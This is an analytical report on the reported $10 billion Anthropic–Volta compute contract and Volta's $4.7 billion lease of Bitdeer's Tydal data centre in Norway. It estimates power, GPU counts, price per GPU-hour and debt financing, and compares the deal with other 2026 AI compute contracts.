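# The Volta–Bitdeer Norway deal in Anthropic's 2026 compute supplier strategy

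## The deal and the terms needed to follow it

The Volta–Bitdeer Norway deal is a pair of contracts for AI computing capacity at Tydal, in the Norwegian region of Trøndelag. In one, an AI laboratory buys $10 billion of capacity from Volta, a cloud company founded in January 2026. In the other, Volta leases data centre space from Bitdeer, a bitcoin mining company, and plans to install Nvidia's machines there. Bitdeer announced the lease on 29 June 2026 without disclosing the tenant or the terms, and disclosed both on 4 August. Volta announced its contract with the laboratory that same day, but did not name the customer. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it as Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed the identification the same day and gave the agreement's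 length as six years.

The two contracts have different parties and lengths, as The Energy Mag pointed out in *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer's $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*. Anthropic pays Volta for a working computing service and has no reported contract with Bitdeer. Volta pays Bitdeer about $4.7 billion over 16 years for halls with power and cooling. Norwegian headlines about a contract worth 55 billion kroner refer to this lease, not Anthropic's purchase.

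### The companies

Anthropic rents most of the computing capacity it uses. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies own the buildings and machines, and they borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. Before the Volta deal, Anthropic was already buying capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others.

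Ricard Boada, Volta's chief executive, and Sofia Gumuzio founded Volta (in full, Volta Infra Holdings) after working in the infrastructure business of Brookfield, a large asset manager. Volta's pitch draws on their background in financing physical projects. *Investing in Volta* (Raghuram and Xu, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that co-led the investment, says that lenders will finance a data centre if a creditworthy customer has signed a long contract, which favours the largest technology companies. Volta offers to arrange the guarantees, equity and debt for each site itself, so that a customer with a weaker balance sheet can still secure capacity for years ahead. It took over the team of Genesis Cloud, which had run a European cloud for AI chips since 2018, to handle the software. *Investing in Volta* presents the company's offer chiefly as a service to start-ups,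 although the one large contract Volta has announced is with a leading AI lab.

Volta raised $300 million at a valuation of $2.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation*. Accounts of who led the round differ. In *Latham Advises a16z on Volta’s US$300 Million Series A* (2026), Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Andreessen Horowitz, named its client and Altimeter, a technology investor, as the leaders, and Nvidia, Dell and Matter as participants. Volta's own release also listed Nvidia and Azora, a Spanish asset manager, as co-leads, according to PYMNTS's *Volta Exits Stealth at $2.4 Billion Valuation to Build AI Infrastructure*.

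On either account, Nvidia makes the chips that Volta will install and owns part of Volta. Dell is in a similar position, since Dell Technologies provides the equipment and Michael Dell's family office invested. The Next Web noted that critics call such arrangements circular because suppliers help to fund their own customers and losses could spread if demand for AI falls short. Raghuram and Xu, who are investors in Volta and so not neutral, wrote that it had put the Norwegian project together without a financial backstop from Nvidia or any of the largest cloud companies.

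Bitdeer is a Nasdaq-listed company that still earns much of its income from mining bitcoin, and it mined 990 bitcoin in June 2026. Mining requires cheap electricity and large grid connections, which AI data centres also need. Bitdeer has about three gigawatts of operating and planned power capacity worldwide, and it is converting some of that capacity into data centres with long leases. Its subsidiary Tydal Data Center AS owns the Norwegian site, which runs on hydropower.

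### Terms

The terms come from the cloud business, property and banking. The table defines each one as it is used throughout this report and shows where it fits in the deal.

| Term | Meaning | In this deal |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The processing capacity of specialised chips used to train and run AI models | What Anthropic reportedly buys from Volta for $10 billion |
| Hyperscaler | One of the largest cloud companies, here Amazon, Google and Microsoft | None is a party to either contract |
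| Neocloud | A newer, smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Nscale or Lambda | Volta |
| Colocation lease | A lease of powered and cooled data centre space in which the tenant installs its own machines | Bitdeer provides the halls at Tydal and Volta brings the computers |
| IT megawatts | The power available to the computers themselves | 121 |
| Gross megawatts | IT megawatts plus cooling and losses | 133 |
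| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's 2026 generation of AI systems, combining Vera processors with Rubin GPUs, the chips that do most of the AI calculation | The machines Volta plans to install |
| Minimum commitment, or take-or-pay | A sum the customer owes whether or not it uses the capacity | If the $10 billion is one, Anthropic owes it even for idle machines |
| Letter of credit | A bank's promise to pay a creditor if the bank's client does not | Banks are to cover about $1.3 billion of what Volta owes Bitdeer |
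| Short-term compute | Capacity bought at short notice for a short period | The opposite of Volta's six-year contract |
| Anthropic Direct | Anthropic's programme of leasing chips and data centres from partners and relying less on the large clouds | A near relative: the Volta contract also bypasses the hyperscalers, but Volta holds the lease |
| Prospectus | Anthropic's Form S-1, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its share listing | Dated 26 October 2026, almost twelve weeks after Bloomberg's report, and amended on 2 and 10 November |

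Reports on the Tydal site give its capacity as 121, 133 or 180 megawatts. A data centre draws more electricity than its computers use, and engineers measure the overhead as the ratio of total power to the power that reaches the computers. Bitdeer expects a ratio of about 1.1 at Tydal, according to W.Media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026). Multiplying 121 by 1.1 gives 133, so both figures describe the same leased capacity. The 180 megawatts are the gross capacity of the whole campus, including two more halls, totalling 47 megawatts, that Bitdeer is building for other customers.

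Anthropic buys compute through long-term minimum commitments, including the Volta contract, and through short-term purchases at a higher price. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned that the company's cloud commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed, since its own customers can leave at any time. Short-term compute avoids that risk, and Anthropic buys it when demand exceeds the capacity it has under long contracts, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explained in *Anthropic, Amended*. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to the amended prospectus of 2 November, which Rijo (2026) covered in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

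Anthropic also plans to move further from the hyperscalers than renting from a neocloud. Its October prospectus includes plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

### From the site contract to the debt sale

On 30 March 2026, before it had announced a tenant, Bitdeer said that a Norwegian contractor, Data Center Installations AS, would convert the Tydal site into an AI data centre, mainly for colocation of Vera Rubin systems. It said the work might finish as early as December (Bitdeer, 2026).

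On 29 June, Bitdeer (2026) announced that Tydal Data Center AS had signed the lease but that it was not yet in force. It depended on conditions outside Bitdeer's control, including "certain external customer and supplier arrangements" that the tenant still had to complete. Bitdeer did not disclose the tenant, capacity, length or price, and expected the lease to take effect within about a month, as The Energy Mag reported in *Bitdeer Signs Conditional Lease for Norway AI Data Center Site*. The wording suggests that Volta had not yet completed its contract with its AI lab at the end of June, and that it would not commit to the building until it had a customer for the machines. Bitdeer's shares fell by roughly 7% that day.

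The missing details all came out on 4 August. Bitdeer named Volta's subsidiary Volta Tydal AS as the tenant and published the main terms. Volta, which had operated out of public view until then, announced its investors and its $10 billion contract. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer. Bitdeer's shares rose 23% before the market opened and then gave up much of the gain, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026).

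Financing for the machines took longer. By 27 August, JPMorgan had begun to approach lenders about a $5 billion debt package for Volta, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*, again citing unnamed people. Volta had already announced a $5 billion programme with Azora, and nobody had said whether this was the same money. On 13 October, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that debt for the Norwegian project was on the market that week. They took its high interest rates and a credit-rating provision as signs that lenders were nervous. This fits poorly with the August post by Raghuram and Xu, which said Volta had already assembled the project's infrastructure debt.

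Bitdeer aims to bring the first half of the leased capacity into service by 31 December 2026 and the second half by 31 March 2027. As of early December 2026, neither date has passed.

Reports give Volta's age as anything from a week to seven months because they count from different events. *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic* (Young, 2026) cites company filings showing that Boada set it up in January with £1 of share capital. Counting from then gives Young's six months in early August and the seven months in Stanciuc's report at the end of that month. "Week-old", in Stanciuc's earlier headline, counts loosely from the public launch, since Raghuram and Xu's launch post has the same date as Bloomberg's report. The full title of The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* adds that the company "didn't exist six months ago", which is off by a few days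 or weeks if the January filing is right. January is the date that matters for judging Volta as a supplier, because it shows that the company had had about half a year to hire people and find sites. Young put its staff at about 100.

### What the companies have confirmed

The lease is the better documented of the two contracts. Bitdeer, a listed company, published the tenant's name, the capacity, the term and the expected payments, but described the end user only as a "leading AI lab". Its Norwegian subsidiary called the lab American in a statement carried in Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026). According to the article's caption, the customer, whose identity was secret for the time being, would sell AI services to Europe.

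Volta has confirmed a 133-megawatt site in Norway and a $10 billion partnership with an AI lab, which it did not name. Raghuram and Xu, who both sit on Volta's board, linked the $10 billion to the Norwegian site but did not name the customer either. The Next Web attributed the six-year term to Volta, while WowTale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026) attributed it to Bloomberg's sources.

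Volta is the source for the contract's existence and size, and Bloomberg is the source for Anthropic's identity as the client. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra*, Boada did not name the client, and Anthropic and Bitdeer declined to comment. Young wrote that Volta had described the Norwegian project as part of a partnership with Anthropic, which seems to imply that Volta had identified its customer. The other accounts from the same days agree that it had not, so Young probably merged the company's announcement with Bloomberg's story.

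Most later coverage drops the caution without confirming that Anthropic is the customer. Stanciuc stated the Anthropic contract as fact on 27 August, and Semafor's summary of the report by DiMauro and Hoffman called the project "Anthropic-backed". Cape Fear Advisors' chart of Anthropic's commitments, drawn from the November amendment to its listing papers, does not settle the matter. It names SpaceX, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom and groups the remaining suppliers under "others", which could easily include a $10 billion contract. Anthropic is probably the customer, because the sum and the site match Volta's own announcement and Anthropic declined to comment when it could have denied the story, but the identification still rests on a report from unnamed sources.

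Neither company has published the contract's payment schedule, the remedies if Volta delivers late, or whether the $10 billion is a minimum commitment. Volta's finances are also private for now, since its first accounts are not due until the end of September 2027. It is unclear how much of the $10 billion Anthropic will spend at Tydal, and any price per megawatt depends on that share. Raghuram and Xu's wording assigns the whole sum to Norway, but The Energy Mag noted that the companies had not disclosed the share, and Volta plans further sites in Texas and Wyoming.

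## The machines, power and price behind the $10 billion

Spread evenly over six years, $10 billion is about $1.67 billion a year. If all of it pays for capacity at Tydal, the price is about $13.8 million a year for each of the 121 IT megawatts, or $12.5 million for each of the 133 gross megawatts. Neither company has published a unit price, so these figures come only from dividing the reported totals. A price per GPU is harder to work out because Volta has not announced how many machines it will install, which depends mainly on how much power each one draws.

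### The Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia sells Vera Rubin systems in several sizes. The main one for large AI data centres is the NVL72, a cabinet, or rack, in which 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors work as one machine. Volta has not named the model it will use at Tydal, but it will most likely be the NVL72. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists preliminary specifications for each GPU of 288 gigabytes of fast memory and a peak speed of 50 petaflops (50 quadrillion operations a second) at the low numerical precision often used to run trained models.

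The datasheet compares the rack with the GB200 NVL72, which Nvidia first shipped in 2024. On Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available Chinese model, Nvidia claims that each megawatt produces up to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), at a tenth of the cost per token. The gain in training is smaller. Nvidia projects that a quarter as many GPUs could train a very large model in the same time, one month. In July 2026, Nvidia reported that CoreWeave, the first AI cloud to get the new racks running, had measured a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt on another model, DeepSeek-R1. This test on actual hardware gives some support to Nvidia's claim, but CoreWeave rents out these machines and so has an interest in the result.

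The cloud vendor Spheron pointed out that Nvidia does not publish a power figure for the Vera Rubin NVL72, and traced the two widely cited numbers, about 190 and 230 kilowatts, to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. Manufacturers' documents support the higher number. Supermicro, which builds the racks, sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives about 225 kilowatts for a rack of smaller Rubin systems with 64 GPUs. Schneider Electric designed data halls for the previous generation, the GB300, with up to 142 kilowatts per rack, so the new rack needs roughly 60% more power.

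Kuo's two numbers correspond to two power settings for the same rack, which Nvidia calls Max-P and Max-Q. With Max-P, an operator reserves enough power for every rack to run at its peak all the time. Max-Q lets the operator reserve less and shift power between racks as their work changes. Nvidia claims that Max-Q allows up to 30% more GPUs to run on the same amount of power, because racks with different workloads rarely all peak together.

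### How many GPUs 121 megawatts can run

Tydal's 121 megawatts of IT power could run 533 racks at 227 kilowatts each, but that would leave no power for the storage, networking and other equipment that the racks need. Supermicro's blueprint includes this equipment and requires 5 megawatts for a unit of 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks, with the racks themselves using only about 3.6 megawatts. On that basis, Tydal's IT power could supply 24 units, with 27,648 GPUs. Supermicro does not specify whether the 5 megawatts include cooling. If they do, the calculation should use Tydal's 133 gross megawatts, which would be enough for two more units.

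Other developers plan to fit more GPUs into each megawatt. Nscale, a London neocloud, intends to run about 430,000 Rubin GPUs for Microsoft on 1.35 gigawatts, according to The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026). That is 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of all other power use. In Portugal, Nscale (2026) announced more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs for Microsoft alongside a new 200-megawatt building, or about 3 kilowatts each if all of them go into it. At the West Virginia density, Tydal would hold about 38,500 GPUs. It could hold at most about 45,800, assuming Kuo's lower figure of 190 kilowatts and no power for other equipment.

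The middle estimate is about $4.94 per GPU-hour ($1.67 billion ÷ 38,500 GPUs ÷ 8,760 hours in a year).

| Assumption about power | Racks | GPUs | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's complete 5-megawatt units | 384 | 27,600 | $6.88 |
| Nscale's planned density in West Virginia | 535 | 38,500 | $4.94 |
| Kuo's 190 kilowatts per rack, nothing for other equipment | 636 | 45,800 | $4.15 |

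The middle row is the most plausible because it reflects what a developer has planned for the same chips, but a figure anywhere from $4.50 to $6.90 would be unsurprising. All three prices apply only if every GPU is available from the first day to the last. If the six years start when Bitdeer hands over the first half of the capacity and Anthropic pays the full rate throughout, the three-month wait for the second half raises the price by about 2%. At 80% utilisation, a price of $4.94 works out to about $6.20 for each hour Anthropic uses.

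### Where the yearly $1.67 billion goes

Volta's largest expense is almost certainly the machines. Tom's Hardware reported that Morgan Stanley estimates a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack will cost the large cloud companies about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Bernstein, another investment bank, expects $9.1 million because memory prices are rising, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Volta buys far less than those companies, so it may pay more per rack. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, which draws on purchase orders from August 2026, puts a GB300 rack at about $5 million, a quarter more than Morgan Stanley's figure.

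At $7.8 million each, 535 racks cost about $4.2 billion, and at $9.1 million they cost $4.9 billion. Both totals are close to the $5 billion of debt that JPMorgan reportedly sought from lenders in August. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity, including the building, can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. That gives a rough upper limit of about $6 billion for 121 megawatts, which is above both rack totals.

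The rent is better documented. It averages about $290 million a year over the lease. Because it rises 3% annually, the average for the first six years is closer to $250 million. The Energy Mag reported that Volta also reimburses Bitdeer for electricity. Running 133 megawatts around the clock takes about 1.17 million megawatt-hours a year, so each $10 increase in the price per megawatt-hour adds about $12 million to the annual bill. Volta has not published its power price or interest rate, and the table uses assumed values for both.

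| Part of the yearly price | Middle estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent and services paid to Bitdeer | $250 million (15%) | – | Calculated from Bitdeer's published terms |
| Electricity | $60 million (4%) | $35–80 million | Assumed $50 per megawatt-hour (range $30–70) |
| Machines | $700 million (42%) | $500–965 million | Estimated racks times the banks' estimated prices, spread over six years |
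| Interest | $190 million (11%) | $105–320 million | Assumed 9% (range 7–11%) on the full cost of the machines, repaid evenly over six years |
| Left for Volta's other costs and profit | $470 million (28%) | $55–780 million | The remainder |

The amount in the last row still has to cover staff, repairs, software, the banks' guarantees and the network that connects the racks. Wing puts the network at several hundred thousand dollars per rack for the previous generation. Under the most expensive set of assumptions, almost nothing remains. The table writes the machines down to zero by the end of year six. If Volta can still rent them out in year seven, the deal is better for it than the table suggests.

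Electricity is a small part of the total under any of these assumptions, so cheap Norwegian hydropower affects the price of this compute less than the cost of the racks or the interest rate on Volta's debt does. Doubling the assumed power price would cost Volta $60 million a year, less than the $115 million it would lose if Bernstein's rack price proved right instead of Morgan Stanley's.

### If other sites share the contract

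All of this assumes that the whole $10 billion is for Tydal. The Energy Mag, summarising Bloomberg's story, wrote that only "part of the service" was expected to come from Tydal. If Tydal accounts for three quarters of the money, the price falls to $10.3 million per IT megawatt per year and about $3.70 per GPU-hour. If Tydal accounts for half, it falls to $6.9 million and about $2.50.

Most of the other evidence favours a high share. StorageReview, covering Volta's launch, described the $10 billion as a partnership to develop the Norwegian site, as Raghuram and Xu did. The Decoder, also working from Bloomberg's story, wrote that the compute comes from Tydal and mentioned no other site. These accounts are not independent, since their information all comes from Volta and Bloomberg.

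Volta's costs are a separate reason to doubt that Tydal accounts for a low share of the $10 billion. In the middle estimate, rent, power, machines and interest at Tydal come to about $1.2 billion a year, or 72% of the yearly payment. If Tydal accounted for half of the contract, it would bring in $833 million a year, while its costs would be about $890 million even with the cheapest assumptions. Volta would then lose money on the site for six years and have to earn it back by renting out old machines afterwards. Lenders would be unlikely to accept that from a company less than a year old. Volta also couldn't fill the gap by renting part of the halls to another customer if all 121 megawatts are for one AI lab, as W.Media reported from Bitdeer's announcement. Tydal therefore probably accounts for at least two thirds of the $10 billion.

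### Other contracts signed in 2026

The closest match is Anthropic's own contract with Nscale. Anthropic agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts of Vera Rubin capacity in West Virginia, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. That is $7.5 billion a year, or $16.3 million per megawatt. Nscale's price is 18% above Volta's if the 460 megawatts are IT power, and 30% above Volta's $12.5 million per gross megawatt if they are gross power. Because the contracts have the same length and the same chips, the similar prices support assigning most of the $10 billion to Tydal. If Tydal accounted for only half, Volta would be charging well under half of what Nscale does per megawatt.

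It is less clear why Nscale charges more. Its first machines are due in late 2027, and Bernstein expects memory to be expensive that year. Nscale's campus also has a supply deal for natural gas generation, while Tydal runs on hydropower. But power is too small a cost to explain the whole price gap. Volta may also have offered a discount to win its first large customer.

SpaceX's prices for capacity at Colossus, its data centre complex, are easier to state per GPU than per megawatt. According to SpaceX's listing papers, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's fee is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that this buys access to roughly 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, which works out to about $5.27 per GPU-hour. The Next Web reported that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000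 GPUs and related equipment, which works out to about $11.46 per GPU-hour.

| Contract | Yearly payment | Per megawatt per year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Volta, if all at Tydal | $1.67 billion | $13.8 million (IT) | $4.94 (estimated GPUs) |
| Anthropic–Nscale | $7.5 billion | $16.3 million | $5.84 (estimated GPUs) |
| Anthropic–SpaceX | $15 billion | No reliable figure | $5.27 |
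| Google–SpaceX | $11 billion | No megawatts reported | $11.46 |

The entry for Anthropic and SpaceX is blank because the available power estimate probably covers only part of the capacity. Techopedia relayed an estimate that Anthropic had secured more than 300 megawatts and around 220,000 GPUs. Dividing $15 billion by 300 megawatts gives $50 million per megawatt, more than three times what Nscale charges. The estimate's GPU count is also a third lower than the one in Fortune.

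The contracts also differ in what a GPU-hour buys. The circulated SpaceX figures imply about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, less than half of what a Rubin GPU needs with its supporting equipment, so many of the chips at Colossus are probably older and slower. If so, Anthropic is paying SpaceX slightly more per hour for a weaker chip. In return, it got capacity in May 2026, at least seven months before Tydal is due to open, and the right to leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX has the same right, which makes the deal less secure for Anthropic than a six-year contract. Google described its own purchase as bridge capacity, a stopgap while demand exceeded its supply, and such purchases usually cost more.

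Suppliers also differ in what they include. Volta bundles cloud software and the day-to-day running of the machines with the hardware, according to StorageReview. A customer that bought bare machines would have to pay for both separately. No one has reported whether Anthropic's $10 billion covers the electricity at Tydal or Volta will bill it separately, though separate billing would change the price by only about 4%.

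Some headline totals don't yield a meaningful unit price. Anthropic said in April that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud technology and secure up to 5 gigawatts, according to The Energy Mag. Dividing the annual spending by the capacity gives $2 million per megawatt per year, a seventh of Volta's price. But this calculation uses the minimum spending and the maximum capacity, which Amazon may take years to reach.

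## Who pays whom, and who loses if a payment stops

Anthropic's payments to Volta, roughly $1.67 billion a year, have to fund almost every other payment in the chain. Volta's largest bill is for the Nvidia machines, which it has to buy before Anthropic can use them. Volta has raised only $300 million from investors, so unless Anthropic pays in advance, it has to borrow nearly the whole cost of the machines.

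### Ten years of rent, six years of income

Volta's 16-year, $4.7 billion lease includes a one-time option to extend it by eight years, which would bring the total to $8 billion, according to Lowenstein Sandler, Bitdeer's law firm. Volta can also leave after ten years without paying a fee, according to Benchmark Equity Research analyst Mark Palmer, whose note The Block reported.

With a 3% annual increase, n years cost R × (1.03ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.03, where R is the first-year cost. For a 16-year total of $4.7 billion, R is about $233 million. The same formula gives $8.0 billion over 24 years, which matches the published figure, so the 3% increases apparently continue through the extension.

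| Years of the lease | Rent and services (calculated) | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | $1.5 billion | Anthropic's contract |
| 7–10 | $1.2 billion | No known customer |
| 11–16 | $2.0 billion | Due only if Volta stays |
| 17–24 | $3.3 billion | Due only if Volta extends the lease |

Volta's lease payments to Bitdeer total $2.7 billion over the first ten years, matching Palmer's figure for the firmly committed part of the lease. Anthropic's contract covers only the first six years, so Volta owes Bitdeer about $1.2 billion for years 7 to 10 with no known customer to fund it. Stanciuc expected lenders to ask about this gap first.

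### Bitdeer's guarantee

Affiliates of JPMorgan and another financial institution are to arrange the $1.3 billion in letters of credit that protect Bitdeer against missed rent. According to Palmer, that equals roughly four and a half years of average rent. Because the rent starts low, the letters would cover slightly more than the first five years. They would also be enough to cover all of years 7 to 10 if they still had their full value then, but it is unclear whether they will.

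Bitdeer can terminate the lease if Volta misses the milestones for arranging this support, but it would then have to find another tenant for halls it had spent heavily to convert. In August it still had about $500 million to spend on the site. It expects to keep about 90% of the lease revenue after operating costs, so a little over two years of rent would recover that $500 million. Bitdeer's risk of loss therefore falls sharply once the banks issue the letters.

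### The $5 billion loan package

The most detailed account of Volta's debt comes from 李, in *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It draws on Bloomberg and on PitchBook LCD, a loan-data service. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were jointly arranging two six-year loans:

- A $1.3 billion loan would provide the cash collateral for Bitdeer's letters of credit.
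- A $3.7 billion loan would pay for about 36,000 Nvidia GPUs.

The GPU count is 36,000, exactly 500 racks of 72. This is close to the middle estimate of 38,500 above and puts the price of Anthropic's contract slightly higher, at about $5.28 per GPU-hour.

Volta borrows $1.3 billion and deposits it as collateral with the banks that issue the letters of credit. If Volta misses its rent, Bitdeer collects from the banks, and the banks take what they paid out of the deposit. The investors who lent Volta the money then bear the loss if Volta can't repay them.

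The banks underwrote only the collateral loan, so they would supply that money themselves if too few investors wanted the loan. They promised only to try to sell the GPU loan. Banks usually underwrite a whole package so that the borrower gets its money whatever the demand, according to 信報財經新聞's *不再兜底 高盛摩通拒絕承銷一筆SI晶片貸款*. Bitdeer's guarantee was therefore fairly secure by October, but buying the computers still depended on outside investors, and Volta could have ended up with a guaranteed lease and no computers.

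Both loans offered investors a yield of 11.21% to 11.75%. They carried interest at 6.25 to 6.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate, and investors could buy them at 97% to 98% of face value. Octus' *Primary Market Braces for Multibillion-Dollar Data Center Wave in Post-Labor Day Rush* reported that early discussions in September had centred on a margin of about 5 points, and mentioned investors' concerns about the terms and Volta's history. On $5 billion, the increase costs Volta another $63–75 million a year. Neither loan had a credit rating, which reduces the number of potential buyers and may explain the rating provision that DiMauro and Hoffman reported.

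At these rates, lenders would receive most of what Anthropic pays. If Volta repays the GPU loan evenly over six years, leaves the collateral loan outstanding throughout and pays 11.5% on both, lenders would get about $980 million a year, or 59% of the $1.67 billion. Bitdeer would get about $250 million. After paying for electricity, Volta would have about $380 million left for staff, repairs, networking and profit. That is $90 million less than the estimate above, which used 9% interest and left out the collateral loan. Interest on the deposit would make up some of the difference.

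The GPU loan may also be too small to buy all the machines. At Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million per rack, 500 racks would cost $3.9 billion. The loan would bring in about $3.6 billion after the discount, and covering the shortfall would take nearly all the $300 million Volta has raised from investors. At Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million per rack, the loan would fall about $900 million short, and Volta would need another source of money.

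### The Azora programme

That other source could be the $5 billion programme with Azora, which Volta (2026) announced in the headline of its launch release. Stanciuc described it as "non-dilutive", meaning Azora would not receive new Volta shares in return. The October reports of the loan sale name JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs but not Azora.

If Azora had already committed $5 billion to Tydal, Volta would have had little reason to offer investors more than 11% for nearly the same sum. The programme could be meant for later sites, such as those in Texas and Wyoming, or the JPMorgan package could be how Volta is raising the programme's money. The evidence does not show which. Adding the two to get $10 billion of available finance would be a mistake, because they may be the same money and the larger loan in the JPMorgan package had no guaranteed buyers.

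### Where matters stood in early December

Investors had until 14 October to commit to the GPU loan. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the loan closed, or on what terms. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a 5 December review of the year's AI hardware debt, omits Volta from its summary chart of completed and pending deals, which is weak evidence either way.

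The $4.7 billion Tydal lease appears to be intact. The highlights of Bitdeer's 10 November results, carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026), still included it, so Bitdeer had probably not used its right to terminate. The highlights do not show whether the banks had issued the letters of credit.

Bitdeer's finances are a risk to Volta. Bitdeer had a net loss of $125.5 million in the third quarter, up from $30.1 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026). If Bitdeer finishes the halls late, interest on Volta's debt still accrues. With the full $5 billion drawn, the interest would be about $45 million a month, and seven months of it would exceed everything Volta has raised from shareholders.

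### After the sixth year

Volta's GPU loan and Anthropic's contract both run for six years, so the contract payments could repay the loan. In August, CoreWeave's lenders closed a loan that runs for about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026).

Volta's harder problem is the collateral loan, which also falls due after six years. If Bitdeer still requires the letters of credit for years 7 to 10, the banks will still hold the cash that Volta needs to repay its lenders. Volta would have to borrow again, find another guarantor or persuade Bitdeer to accept less security.

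The rent for those years is more manageable, averaging $291 million a year, plus about $60 million for electricity. Across 36,000 GPUs, that comes to $1.11 per GPU-hour, about a fifth of the price Anthropic is paying now. Volta would own the machines by then, so it could rent them out cheaply and still pay Bitdeer. It could also replace them with newer ones if the old GPUs no longer earned enough to justify the power they used. The gap could still bankrupt Volta if it had spent its earlier profits on expansion, but it would have a valuable grid connection and six years to find a customer.

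A failure to pay in the first few years would be much more expensive. If Anthropic stopped paying after two years, Volta would still owe about $2.5 billion on the GPUs under the even repayment assumed above, or $69,000 per GPU. A new GPU costs about $108,000 at Morgan Stanley's rack price, so lenders would need to sell the used ones for nearly two thirds of the new price to recover their money. 李 noted that the resale value would depend on demand and on how quickly new generations arrive. Volta's shareholders would lose their money before the lenders did, while Bitdeer could draw on its letters of credit and look for a new tenant.

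### Whose credit the lenders rely on

Investors have stronger support in another financing for Anthropic's compute. In 2026, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a group that committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the equipment that secures it.

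Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the sale of the racks. It then covers what investors in that $30 billion are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Investors in the other $4.5 billion have no such backing and are repaid only after the first group.

Most of the protected debt pays 5.75%, and the unprotected part pays 8.5%. Epoch AI pointed out that the 2.75-point difference is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected investors also get paid first.

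The chain at Lake Mariner, a data centre project that will also serve Anthropic, is more like the one at Tydal. TeraWulf owns the buildings, as Bitdeer does in Norway. Fluidstack, another neocloud, rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, as Volta is due to do. But at Lake Mariner, Google backs Fluidstack's rent. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt. At Tydal, the letters of credit serve a similar purpose, but Volta has to borrow the cash behind them.

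| Debt | Amount | Interest or yield | Whom or what the lenders rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-led financing, larger protected part | $24 billion | 5.75% | Anthropic, then Broadcom |
| CoreWeave, March 2026 | $8.5 billion | About 7% | Meta, CoreWeave's customer |
| Lake Mariner | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Fluidstack, then Google |
| Apollo-led financing, unprotected part | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Anthropic and the resale value of the racks |
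| CoreWeave, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 10.44% | CoreWeave's own guarantee and its customers |
| Volta, as offered in October 2026 | $5.0 billion | 11.21–11.75% | Volta's ability to deliver, Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the GPUs |

The unprotected investors in the Apollo deal and Volta's lenders both depend on Anthropic, but Volta's lenders were to earn about 3 percentage points more. On the GPU loan alone, that difference is $100–121 million in the first year. Part of it compensates the lenders for the risk of having a new company between them and Anthropic. Even if Anthropic met all its obligations, they could lose money if Volta failed to build or run the site.

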